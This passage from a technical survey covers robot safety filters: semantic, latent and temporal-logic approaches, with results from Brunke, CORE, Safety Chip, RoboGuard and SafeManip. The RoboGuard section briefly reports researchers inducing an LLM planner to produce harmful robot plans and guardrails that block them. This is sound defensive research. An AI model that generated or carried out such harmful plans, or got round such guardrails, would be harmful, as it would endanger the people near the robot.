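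This calculation doesn't require the agent's own probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, and argue for using the probabilities the doctor should have had. A robot could likewise use tested failure rates for shelves instead of its policy's estimate. With those rates and a causal model, a filter could estimate how much a command raises the risk.

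### Is it enough to forbid the outcome?

A defender of simpler filters can reply that a filter can prevent harm without determining cause or intent. If the filter never lets the arm touch a shelf with a vase on it, nobody has to find out whether the shelf's bracket was failing. If it never lets the robot serve peanuts to a guest with a known allergy, it refuses the request whether or not the host means harm. These rules require the state to include the vase and the allergy, but they don't require simulating what would have happened otherwise or inferring what the user intends.

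This works well when the robot's own action completes the harm, the harm is serious, and refusing has little downside. For example, a filter can forbid pouring ammonia into bleach because there is hardly ever a good reason to do it. For the shelf, the rule also blocks some touches that would have made no difference, but that matters little if the robot can go around it.

The rule forbids too much when the same outcome can be part of helping someone. Beckers and colleagues discuss a woman who breaks another woman's arm while pulling her from a fast-moving river. A robot with a strict rule against injuring people would have to leave the swimmer in the water. Adding an exception for rescues brings back the counterfactual question, since the filter must determine whether the swimmer would have drowned and whether a gentler grip would have worked. A rule against handing over anything that could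 injure someone would similarly stop a kitchen robot from passing a knife to a cook.

The wording of the rule can also create duties that nobody intended. The rule "The robot never knocks a vase off a shelf" restricts only the robot's actions. If the rule is instead "No vase in the flat ever breaks", a robot standing still in the next room violates it when the failing bracket gives way. To enforce the second rule, a filter would have to make the robot inspect brackets and catch falling shelves. A similar rule about burns could require the robot to keep residents away from their own stove. Limiting the duty to harms that the robot causes avoids this, but then the designer again needs a definition of causing.

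A designer could instead have the filter compare each command with its backup policy, and block the command only if it makes the harm more likely than the backup would. This uses Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ, with the backup as the only alternative. The filter would stop the arm from touching the sound shelf but would not require the robot to rescue the vase on the failing one. It would allow the swimmer's rescue if a broken arm counts as less serious than drowning.

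The comparison still depends on the default action. If the default is to stand still, standing still can never count as harm, because the filter compares it with itself. With that default, the Waymo taxi that stopped in front of an ambulance in Austin would score zero harm the whole time it stayed there.

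## How much is gained by adding objects and learned predictions to the filter?

To keep a full cup away from a laptop, a collision filter needs only a larger state and failure set. Semantic safety filters add labelled objects to the state and get the list of dangerous combinations from a language model. Latent safety filters learn the state from recorded images, and people mark which images show a failure. Both then use a barrier condition or reachability analysis, as a collision filter does.

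### From a list of objects to forbidden regions

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a semantic filter for a seven-joint Franka arm. Before the arm moves, a program makes a three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 colour and depth images. It divides each image into objects, merges the views of each object into a cloud of points, and gives the cloud the best-matching label from a fixed list of categories. An object missing from the list therefore gets the label of something else.

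The program then asks GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, a series of narrow questions. Each names the held object, one object in the scene and one of 12 spatial relations, such as above, under or around. The program repeats each question several times and takes the majority answer. It also asks whether the arm should approach the object more cautiously and whether it may rotate what it holds. Under the resulting rules, a cup of water must not go above a laptop, must approach it slowly and must stay upright. A dry sponge may pass over the laptop at any angle.

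The program turns "above the laptop" into a barrier function by copying the laptop's points upwards beyond the arm's reach and fitting a smooth closed surface around the column they form. A function g equals 1 on this surface and is larger outside it, so the filter can use h = g − 1 as its barrier function. For a simple column with half-width a, g = (x/a)² along a horizontal line through the middle, where x is the gripper's distance from the middle.

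The rule for caution changes how fast h may fall. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues used dh/dt ≥ −h² for normal motion and dh/dt ≥ −h²/4 for cautious motion. If a gripper is 8 cm outside a column with a half-width of 20 cm, h is about 1, and approaching at v metres per second makes h fall by about 14v per second. The gripper may then approach at up to about 7 cm/s normally, but at less than 2 cm/s when caution applies.

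The upright rule is weaker. The filter adds a penalty for rotation to the quantity it minimises, so it can still tilt the cup if the other constraints leave no better command.

In the tests, an operator steered the arm along 40 trajectories for each method, in three scenes and with different objects in the gripper. The table gives the average share of time in which the arm violated at least one constraint.

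| Held object and scene | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Cup of water, laptop and books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Lit candle, balloons and paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Knife, balloons and paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column show that the filter kept the arm out of the regions it had generated. They don't show that those were the right regions, because Brunke and colleagues counted violations against the same generated list. They tested the list separately on more than 50 constraints with known correct answers. The language model found 99 percent of the correct constraints, but only 60 percent of the constraints it listed were correct. At those rates, a scene with 50 real constraints would also get about 33 needless ones. When the model was prompted for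 the whole list at once, it found 78 percent of the correct constraints, and only 29 percent of those it listed were correct. The researchers had adjusted the prompt until they were satisfied with its accuracy, so the lists could be worse in an unfamiliar home.

The filter also ran in a real kitchen with learned policies, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup into a microwave and from putting a pressurised spray can on a stove. The spray can could explode long after the arm has let go, but the filter needs no model of heat to prevent this because it only has to treat the space above the stove as forbidden for that object.

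The language model receives the words "cup of water" in the question, so something else must already have established that the cup is full. The map also assumes that nothing moves except what the robot carries.

### Rules from the robot's own camera

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a filter that generates its rules while a mobile robot drives through places that nobody has mapped for it. The designer gives only general guidance, such as following pedestrian social norms. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, turns the camera image into short rules, each made of an object and one of four spatial terms. For example, "around the wet-floor sign" and "between the traffic cones" mark unsafe areas, while "on the floor" marks a safe one.

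A second network finds each object's pixels. For "around", the software widens that patch of the image, and for "between" it fills the space that the objects enclose. It then uses depth measurements to transfer these areas to a map with 20-centimetre cells. The software counts how often each cell has appeared safe and unsafe, and the robot may enter a cell if at least half of the sightings were safe. The barrier function h is the distance to the nearest edge of the permitted area. The robot may approach that edge at up to a quarter of the distance per second, which is 0.25 m/s from 1 metre away.

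Ravichandran and colleagues ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the robot's controller aimed for a place it should not enter, such as the area behind a line of cones. In the other half, the robot's route was harmless and the filter was supposed to allow it.

| Source of the rules | Harmless routes completed | Unsafe routes prevented |
|---|---|---|
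| Correct rules supplied by the researchers | 100% | 97% |
| CORE | 97% | 93% |
| Language model that has not seen the scene | 93% | 17% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

The third row is the most informative comparison because that filter had the same spatial terms and enforcement, but a language model wrote its rules before the robot set off. Those rules could cover a hazard sign but not what a particular row of cones meant.

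The researchers then tested CORE on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in 30 laboratory trials. The robot completed 13 of 15 harmless routes, and CORE prevented 13 of 15 unsafe ones. In one of the four failures, the vision-language model produced a rule that was too strict. The other three came from misplaced boundaries and misidentified objects.

None of the seven failures in the 90 simulated and real trials occurred because the filter let the robot cross a correctly placed boundary. In two simulated trials, the model detected a hazard too late. In another, errors in the depth data produced a false obstacle.

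CORE's probabilistic guarantee accounts for missed detections. As the robot gets closer to a hazard and takes more images, the chance that it misses the hazard in all of them falls. If it had a 0.7 probability of detecting the hazard in each image, and the images were independent, it would miss the hazard in three images out of three 2.7 percent of the time. But successive images are similar, so glare that hides a sign in one will probably hide it in the next. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore assume a lower detection rate than they measured, and reserve a third of the permitted risk for scenes in which the model never detects the hazard.

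The method guarantees that at least 90 percent of journeys stay out of unsafe areas. This guarantee depends on detection rates from 100 images of the test environments and on a clear radius of 4 metres at the start. In simulation, the method prevented 28 of 30 unsafe routes, which is consistent with the guarantee but also with a true rate between about 79 and 98 percent. If more than about 3 percent of scenes in a new environment contain a hazard that the model cannot recognise, the share of the risk reserved for such hazards is too small.

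### Learning the state from video

Some harms can't be described as a place the robot must not enter. A robot can safely lift a bag of sweets by its open end, but if it pulls the closed end up sharply, the sweets fall out. The gripper may pass through the same positions in both cases. To predict which motion spills the sweets, a designer would have to write equations for a soft bag and dozens of loose sweets.

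Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace those equations with a world model. From the current latent z, the model predicts the next latent z′ for each action. People mark the recorded images in which sweets have already fallen out, and a classifier learns a margin ℓ(z) that is positive for safe scenes and negative for spills. Reachability analysis then assigns each latent the value

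V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

where the maximum is over the robot's possible actions. Suppose a bag is upside down but nothing has left it yet, so its margin is still +0.5. If every action leads to a spill with a value of −1, the bag's value is also −1. One step earlier, the robot could either pull the bag into that position or lower it to safety. The earlier state therefore has a positive value, but the filter refuses the pull because V(z′) is negative. It replaces the pull with the action that leads to the highest value.

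For the real robot, a latent consists of about 98,000 numbers, far too many for computing V on a grid. A reinforcement-learning algorithm approximates V instead, training only on the world model's predictions. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random motions, 150 of lifts without a spill and 150 of lifts with one.

In the main experiment, a policy picked up an open bag of Skittles. The researchers had deliberately trained it on bags with the opening sealed from inside, so that it learned to lift them by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. A better policy, trained on safe lifts, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

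In the second experiment, a simulated robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. A collision filter could not express this rule because the task requires contact. Without a filter, the policy toppled a red block in 36 percent of 50 runs. The latent filter reduced this to 20 percent and raised the share of successful runs from 64 to 80 percent. In one unsafe run that the researchers examined, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks lay on the table, but the value had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

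The filter can prevent only accidents that its world model can predict. It worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from classic and peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer than the Skittles bags whose motion the world model had learned. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the bags as similar but the learned dynamics were wrong for the M&M's bags.

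The encoder can also discard the cause of a hazard. In the maze experiment of Mootz and colleagues, the planner's encoder lost the block, while a separate encoder trained only on safety labels kept it using just 20 numbers. The filter built on the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions at nearly every miss rate they tried. Its advantage disappeared only when all the filters were allowed to miss 20 percent of hazards.

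### When the training data lack the accident

A world model can make confident predictions about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car drives towards a forbidden region that no training recording enters. The predicted images show the car jumping away to a safe place, so the filter lets it continue.

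The remedy adds one number, u, to the state. Several networks predict the next latent, and u measures how much they disagree beyond the randomness each one predicts. A state counts as a failure if the classifier labels it as one or if u exceeds a threshold ε. The filter then uses reachability analysis to steer the robot away from known accidents and from actions whose results the model cannot predict.

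The threshold, ε, comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets limits from held-out examples. The researchers compute an uncertainty score for each held-out recording, sort the scores and choose one near the top. With 99 recordings and a 10 percent tolerance, they choose the 90th-smallest. The score of a new recording from the same source then has at most a 10 percent chance of exceeding ε.

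This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often unfamiliar accidents go undetected, because the researchers have no examples of such accidents to calibrate on. Seo and colleagues also point out that predictions can be wrong in situations that count as familiar.

In a simulated task, the robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the policy failed in 41 percent of runs without a filter, in 30 percent with the ordinary latent filter and in 20 percent with the uncertainty-aware one. With the extra caution, the share of actions that the filter overrode rose from 7 to 38 percent, and the share of runs that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 1 to 8 percent.

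### Changing the rule at run time

All these latent filters learn a fixed list of failures, so a new rule requires new training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure with a picture. To keep sweets out of one corner of a table, the user supplies a picture of sweets in that corner. The filter treats the current scene as a failure if its latent is too similar to the picture's. During training, the algorithm picks random recorded images as the forbidden outcome, so the value function learns to take any of them as an input.

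Using a real arm that swept chocolates with a brush, the researchers replayed 30 motions that had brought the chocolates close to a forbidden region. With the filter on, the chocolates came closer than the permitted distance less than 2 percent of the time. The filter also recognised a forbidden region between two others, while three separately trained filters with fixed regions all missed it.

However, "similar" here refers to the positions of objects. The world model's raw latents were a poor guide to similarity, so the researchers trained an additional network on examples labelled by those positions. A user can therefore choose where the chocolates must not go, but a picture of a wet keyboard would not teach the filter about spills. Agrawal and colleagues also claim results only for images that the world model saw in training.

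People state rules more naturally in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a latent filter that takes its constraint as a sentence. In a block-stacking test, the filter steered the arm to the specified block in at least 80 percent of cases in all but one setting. The arm completed a stack in the right order much less often, partly because the filter's evasive motion sometimes moved part of the arm out of view of the camera the filter relies on.

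Most of these filters don't change the policy's actions until the value reaches a threshold, and then they take over completely. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the learned value as a barrier function so that the filter can correct actions gradually. This doesn't widen the range of harms the filter can represent.

### Hazards that the camera cannot see

Besides the experiment with an opaque bottle of rice, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. With both a colour camera and a thermal camera, it did so in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it lifted the pan in only 3 of 20.

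The researchers estimated how much an image from each camera reduces the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot. A thermal image removed about 80 percent of it and a colour image about 22 percent. A classifier that used only colour images was still right 87 percent of the time, mostly because overheating was rare in the data. Its accuracy fell to 63 percent when safe and unsafe images counted equally, a problem that a designer could easily miss by looking only at the first accuracy figure.

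For the rice bottle, colour images removed 96 percent of the uncertainty about whether a spill had happened, because spilled rice is visible. But they didn't show beforehand whether the bottle was full, so a camera that is enough to recognise a harm may not help prevent it.

Kim and colleagues partly solved the wax problem. They trained the world model to predict thermal images from colour ones, then removed the thermal camera. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour images contained no more information about temperature than before, but the model had learned that lifting a pan cools it. The earlier model had wrongly predicted that lifting would lead to overheating, so its filter did not favour lifting.

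With the colour camera alone, the new filter still couldn't time its interventions accurately. Converted to temperatures, they averaged about 67 °C, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. With the thermal camera, they averaged about 71 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. A robot with only the colour camera would protect the wax but often take it off the heat too soon.

### What becomes of the guarantee?

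With a semantic filter, the barrier condition proves, under its usual premises, that the arm stays out of the generated regions. But the proof covers water spilled on the laptop only if the rules include the laptop, the laptop is labeled correctly and the region is in the right place. The probability of harm is at most the sum of the probabilities that a rule is missing, that a boundary is misplaced and that enforcement fails. If these probabilities were 1, 5 and 0.01 percent, perfect enforcement would lower the bound only from 6.01 to 6 percent.

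Latent filters also lose part of the proof, because their value function is an approximation and a positive value no longer guarantees that a safe action exists. Nakamura and colleagues measured this error in a simulated car task simple enough to solve exactly. The latent filter's evasive policy prevented a collision from 240 of the 250 starting positions where one was avoidable, compared with 246 for a policy trained on the car's true position and heading. They state that their real system has no formal assurance, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine.

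Conformal calibration restores a statistical guarantee for single components. Agrawal and colleagues calibrate the similarity measure but not the value function that uses it. Kim and colleagues calibrate the whole decision to allow a pour, aiming to let through at most about 12 percent of spills. The measured rate was 14 percent, slightly above the target. All such guarantees assume that future situations resemble the calibration data, and this assumption can fail when, for example, a household buys a different brand of sweets.

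### Which harms of context and delay can these filters express?

The following table applies both designs to hazards from earlier sections. Its entries are inferences from how the filters work, not test results.

| Hazard | Semantic filter | Latent filter |
|---|---|---|
| Full cup above a laptop | Yes, if it knows that the cup is full | Yes, if sensors reveal the contents and people have labelled such scenes |
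| Basket left on the stairs | Yes, as a forbidden place | Yes, if people label the placement itself as a failure |
| Lamp cord caught on a pitcher | Not with regions around single objects | Yes, if the cord is visible and the recordings include dragged objects |
| Peanuts for an allergic guest | Only if someone states the allergy | Not from images of the guest |
| Soup boiling over after the robot has left | Only by a stricter rule, such as never turning on the hob | Not without a lasting record of the soup |
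| Resident adds ammonia to the robot's bucket of bleach | Only by a stricter rule, such as never filling the bucket | Only by a similar restriction |

Delay is harder for latent filters than the formula for V suggests. To make the learning converge, Nakamura and colleagues train with a modified version:

V(z) = (1 − β)ℓ(z) + β·min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

where β is slightly less than 1. Suppose a spill has become unavoidable, and the margin is +1 until it happens and −1 afterwards. Then the value k steps before the spill is 1 − 2βᵏ. With β = 0.99 and 15 steps a second, as on their real robot, the value is negative only in the last 4.6 seconds. A robot that needs 90 seconds to get back to the hob would require a β above 0.9995.

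It would also need accurate predictions over 1,350 steps. In the car task, Nakamura and colleagues limited each simulated run to 25 steps, because longer runs could drift into situations unlike any in the training data. The value function can link many short runs, but only if the recordings include the situations in between, which for soup means a pan at every stage of heating.

The world model for the sweets also uses only three consecutive images, which cover about a fifth of a second, so its latent state no longer includes the soup once the robot has turned away from the hob. CORE's map lasts longer, but it records where the robot may go, not what has touched what. Neither kind of filter therefore keeps track of whether a knife has cut raw chicken.

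## What can temporal logic over objects and events add?

A knife that has cut raw chicken should stay away from clean surfaces until someone washes it. To follow this rule, a robot has to keep track of events over an hour or more. Temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about order and timing, can express such a rule exactly. A designer writes the rule as a formula, and a standard algorithm converts the formula into a small program that checks whether the robot follows the rule as it works.

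### Linear and signal temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at each step of a trace, such as "the stove is on". Besides "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), it has operators that refer to later steps:

- G p ("always") means that p holds now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually") means that p holds now or at some later step.
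- p U q ("until") means that q holds now or later, and that p holds at every step before then.

Every run of a robot ends, so researchers often use a version of temporal logic for finite traces. In that version, F p is false if p has not come true by the last step.

The until operator is easy to misuse. "Touch nothing clean U washed" also requires the washing to happen, so a run that ends with the dirty knife in the sink violates it. The weak until, p W q, drops this requirement. If q never comes true, p only has to hold until the end of the run.

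Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities, such as temperature or tilt, and adds time limits to the operators. F[0,10] p means that p holds at some moment in the next ten minutes. An STL formula also has a robustness value, which is the margin by which it holds or fails. If a cup must stay within 15 degrees of upright for five seconds and its largest tilt is 12 degrees, the robustness is 3 degrees. With a largest tilt of 17 degrees, the robustness is −2 degrees. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the period, while "eventually" takes the largest. If a hot plate has ten minutes to cool to 50 °C and reaches 44 °C at its coolest, the robustness is 6 °C.

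In reachability analysis, the value of a state is the robustness of "always stay out of the failure set" if the robot acts optimally from that state on.

*MANIGUARD* (2026), a test suite for robot arms, lists some existing monitors that report only whether an LTL formula holds and others that compute a robustness value during the run. It also notes that several recent safety tests for robot arms mainly check one state at a time, so they can do little to test rules about the order of events.

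### Four household rules as formulas

In the table, "raw" means the knife touches raw meat, and "clean" means it touches a clean surface. "Lift" means the robot lifts a filled container, "down" means it puts the container down, and "new" means it begins another task. "Stove" means the stove is on, and "leave" means the robot leaves the kitchen.

| Rule | Formula | What a filter can block |
|---|---|---|
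| A contaminated knife touches no clean surface until washed | G(raw → (¬clean W washed)) | The contact |
| The robot puts a filled container down before it begins a new task | G(lift → (¬new W down)) | The start of the new task |
| The stove is off within ten minutes | G(stove → F[0,10] ¬stove) | Nothing, because it cannot stop the clock |
| The robot does not leave the kitchen while the stove is on | G(stove → ¬leave) | The step through the door |

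The second formula doesn't cover the case where the robot hands the full cup to a resident. "Down" then never comes true, so the robot is not allowed to start another task for the rest of the run. The designer has to write "down or handed over" instead.

The third rule sets a deadline, which a filter that only blocks commands cannot enforce. The fourth rule can substitute for the third because it restricts the robot's own movements. The robot must stay within a few steps of the knob and turn the stove off before it can work anywhere else.

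But neither rule implies the other. A robot that stands in the kitchen while the soup boils over obeys the kitchen rule. A robot that stays with a stew while it simmers for two hours also obeys the kitchen rule, but it breaks the deadline.

Under the kitchen rule, if a household simmers something for 40 minutes on 300 days a year, the robot spends 200 hours a year in the kitchen when it could be folding laundry. If a resident falls in the bathroom and calls for help, the robot must turn off the stove before it leaves, and if the knob jams, it cannot leave at all. An exception for emergencies would solve this, but the robot would then need a reliable way to detect them.

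As with the rules about knives and children, the wording must restrict only the robot's movements. A resident can break the rule "Whenever the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen" by turning on the stove while the robot is in the hall.

### From a formula to an automaton

The program that tracks compliance is a finite automaton, the kind of state machine that Schneider's monitors run. The knife rule needs three states, called clear, dirty and violated. The automaton starts in the clear state. "Raw" moves it to dirty, and "washed" moves it back. If "clean" becomes true in the dirty state, the automaton moves to violated and stays there.

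*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) gives the general definition of a safety automaton, which has a finite set of states, an initial state, a subset of safe states, a set of possible inputs and a transition function that never leads from an unsafe state back to a safe one.

In the following run, the robot cuts chicken and later gets a request for a salad:

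| Step | Proposed action | Proposition it makes true | Monitor's decision | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut the chicken | raw | Allow | Dirty |
| 2 | Put the knife down and fold laundry | none | Allow | Dirty |
| 3 | Pick up the knife for the salad | none | Allow | Dirty |
| 4 | Slice a tomato | clean | Refuse | Dirty |
| 5 | Wash the knife | washed | Allow | Clear |
| 6 | Slice a tomato | clean | Allow | Clear |

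At step 4, the monitor looks up the transition before the robot acts, finds that it leads to the violated state and blocks the action. Whether the folding takes an hour or a day, the automaton stores only its current state. That state is a history variable, like the single bit per dirty cloth, but the algorithm derives it from the formula.

The method is simple to apply when a planner proposes "slice a tomato" as one step, but a filter that receives joint velocities many times a second has no such step to refuse. For such a filter, a designer could let the automaton select the failure set. In the dirty state, a barrier function would treat clean surfaces and food as obstacles and keep the blade away from them. In the clear state, the blade could touch them.

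### Shields

A monitor that checks only the next transition can let the robot enter a state where a violation is inevitable. Suppose the ten-minute deadline is enforceable because the robot has a backup policy that can turn off the stove. Three minutes after turning on the stove, the robot takes out the rubbish through a door that locks behind it. Going through the door breaks no rule, since seven minutes remain, but the robot can no longer get back in to turn off the stove before the deadline.

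A shield is an enforcer that prevents this by combining the automaton with a simplified model of the surroundings. It works backwards from the violations and marks every situation from which the robot cannot be sure of avoiding one. It then blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a marked situation. This is the same idea as reachability analysis, but on a finite graph. In the example, the shield would keep the robot from using the locking door while the stove is on but allow short trips through other doors. It would derive this milder version of the kitchen rule from the deadline.

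*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that builds shields from temporal logic formulas and places them around a learning agent. The shield needs no access to the agent's inner workings, and in every experiment the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. The main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. For the rubbish trip, the model would have to include the lock.

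### Barrier functions with a deadline

A barrier function can enforce a time limit on continuous motion if the safe set changes over time. Suppose a robot must be within 0.5 metres of the stove in 60 seconds. Let d be its distance from the stove in metres and t the time in seconds, and define

h = 12.5 − 0.2t − d

The condition h ≥ 0 keeps the robot inside a circle around the stove. The circle's radius shrinks from 12.5 metres at the start to 0.5 metres after 60 seconds, so a robot that stays inside it arrives on time. With γ = 0.1 per second, the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −γh requires the robot to approach at a speed of at least

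0.2 − 0.1h metres per second

A robot that starts 6.5 metres away has h = 6, so it may move away at up to 0.4 m/s. If it stays where it is, h falls to 2 after 20 seconds, and the robot must then start approaching. At h = 0, it must approach at 0.2 m/s or more.

Lars Lindemann and Dimos Dimarogonas proposed barrier functions of this type for STL in 2019. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), they apply these functions to groups of robots that must satisfy several STL formulas, and test the method in simulation. *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (2023) aims to construct such a function from a single expert demonstration.

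*Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) requires that the time-varying safe set never become empty. The robot must also be able to stay inside the set as it changes. If someone closes the kitchen door, the circle keeps shrinking, but no command can bring the robot closer. The example covers only the trip to the stove, since turning the knob requires a separate skill.

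### Safety Chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) uses an automaton to check a language model's plans. A person states rules in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. The planner, GPT-4, then proposes one action at a time. If an action would break a rule, Safety Chip blocks it and reports the rule to the planner, which then proposes another action.

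The researchers tested the system on 20 household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator, with one to five rules per task. A typical rule required the robot to close the fridge if it had ever opened it. The results below use the more realistic of two sets of rules, which covers objects as well as rooms.

| Planner | Tasks completed | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 94% | 30% |
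| GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt | 100% | 56% |
| Same, with wording from experts | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% |

The 100 percent in the last row was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers counted violations against the same formulas that the automaton enforces, and the simulator supplied the truth of every proposition. The more useful result is that GPT-4 broke at least one rule in 38 to 44 percent of runs even with the rules in its prompt. Wrong translations explain most of the difference between the last two rows.

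Yang and colleagues also tested the system on a Spot robot in a room with 23 objects and landmarks, using two tasks with up to ten rules each. With Safety Chip, the robot completed 98 percent of runs and broke no rules. When the rules were in GPT-4's prompt instead, it obeyed all of them in 75 percent of runs with fewer than five rules, but in none with more than five. These tests assumed perfect formulas and no mechanical failures. Many of the rules, such as turning on the coffee machine before picking up a book, were logic exercises rather than protections against hazards.

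Safety Chip treats the end of a run as an action that it can reject. In one run, the planner proposed to stop after the robot put the book on the shelf, but the rules still required the robot to visit the television and put the mail on a table. Safety Chip rejected the stop, and the planner added the missing tasks. Such a rejection can help with requirements that something eventually happens, but it cannot make the planner choose the missing action, and it does not help if the battery runs out first.

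### RoboGuard

Safety Chip needs somebody to state each rule. Ravichandran and colleagues, who developed the CORE filter, consider this impractical in unfamiliar places because an expert would have to know the surroundings in advance. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system in which a language model writes the formulas instead. RoboGuard starts from three general rules: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. It also receives a list of the robot's possible actions and a map of labelled regions and objects, which the robot updates as it explores.

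The propositions combine actions with places. If the map contains a construction area, the model can write G(¬goto(construction_area)). An automaton then checks the planner's whole plan. If the plan satisfies the safety formulas, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that does satisfy them.

For rules against blocking a place, the model's instructions suggest formulas such as G(goto(exit) → F ¬goto(exit)). This formula, read literally, accepts a plan in which the robot drives to an emergency exit and then answers a question there. The proposition "goto(exit)" describes the command to go there, so it is false at the next step even if the robot hasn't moved. To forbid blocking the exit, the formula would need a time limit and a proposition for the robot's position.

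In simulation, the researchers got the planner to produce harmful plans. The robot carried out 92 percent of them without RoboGuard and about 2 percent with it. They also tested a wheeled Jackal robot with 35 harmful requests. The robot carried out all the resulting plans without RoboGuard and none with it. RoboGuard allowed every harmless task in both settings.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always returns a plan that satisfies its formulas, so the remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas. Writing suitable ones sometimes required the language model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the model wrote formulas without first reasoning step by step, the share of harmful plans that got through in an office building rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. The formulas also cover only what is on the map. In one test on the Jackal, RoboGuard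 had no rule against driving into a person until the robot had found a person.

### SafeManip

Safety Chip and RoboGuard check plans made of named actions. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) applies temporal logic to the movements themselves. Its rules fall into eight categories, including stable grasps, safe release and contamination. Its monitors evaluate recorded runs at 20 steps a second, but do not intervene. The tests cover seven robot policies on 50 simulated kitchen tasks and 40 simpler tabletop tasks.

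In the kitchen tasks, each policy broke at least one rule in 29 to 42 percent of its runs. The average rate rose from 12 percent for the shortest tasks to 60 percent for the longest. Some successful runs contained violations, which a test that checks only the final state would miss.

More training improved the policies' skill but not their safety. Three training methods for the same model raised its success rate from 17.8 to 54.7 percent, but violations per opportunity, such as a grasp or release, stayed at about 0.05.

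The monitors appear reliable in simulation. They reported violations in 0.73 percent of rule checks on human demonstrations of the kitchen tasks, compared with 6.6 percent for the policies. A human reviewer agreed with the monitors on all 81 violations found in the demonstrations and on 19 checks where they had found none.

Getting the formulas right took considerable work. Huang and colleagues began with a readable rule for grasping:

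G(grasped → (stable U released))

This rule wrongly rejects a run that ends with the robot holding the object securely. It can also accept a run in which the object slips out of the gripper, because the sensors may register the slip as a release. The researchers therefore replaced it with two rules. One uses the weak until operator to check that the object doesn't shift while the gripper holds it. The other checks that the release was intended, for instance because the gripper was opening or the object already had support.

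The contamination rule tracks contact from raw meat to a chopping board and then to a plate, and ignores touches that last a second or less. But the simulator has no washing action, so the proposition "sanitized" is always false, and the benchmark can't test whether a robot correctly identifies when a tool is clean again.

The simulator also supplies exact positions and a complete list of contacts, which a real robot would have to estimate from cameras and touch sensors. Huang and colleagues leave open how much less reliable the monitors would be with those estimates.

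### When the propositions are wrong

An automaton's record is only as accurate as its inputs. If the robot holds the knife under the tap and the proposition "washed" becomes true, the automaton returns to the clear state whether or not the blade is clean. The paint-stained cloth posed the same problem. Tsai and colleagues describe three ways a robot can wrongly lift a restriction. It may forget the rule when the task changes, mistake an attempted cleaning for a completed one, or confuse two similar tools. An automaton that keeps running between tasks prevents the first error. It can't prevent the other two because they are errors in the propositions, which it cannot check.

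Suppose a robot cuts raw chicken twice a week, and one wash in 20 leaves the knife contaminated. If the end of the washing routine counts as "washed", the automaton treats a contaminated knife as clean about five times a year. With the same formula and a camera check that catches nine out of ten failed washes, this happens about once every two years.

Tsai and colleagues would accept three kinds of evidence for lifting a restriction: a new observation of the same object, a valid confirmation or a trusted physical model. They point to SafeMem, a system that keeps a record of objects and their relationships after the objects leave the camera's view. Researchers have tested it on a physical Franka arm. Such a record could help a robot track which knife touched the chicken, but the robot would still need evidence that the knife is clean.

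### Harms that the formulas leave out

LTL and STL formulas are true or false of one trace at a time, so they cannot express causation. Every such formula has the same truth value for the sound shelf and the failing one.

RoboGuard's formulas also don't account for the user's intent. To prevent manipulation, RoboGuard withholds the user's request from the language model that writes them. Given the same map, the model therefore can't distinguish someone who wants a hammer to hang a picture from someone who wants it to hurt a colleague. If the formulas keep the robot away from the hammer, neither person gets help. None of the harmless tasks in the RoboGuard tests involved finding a tool, so the perfect score on them doesn't show how often the system would refuse such a request.

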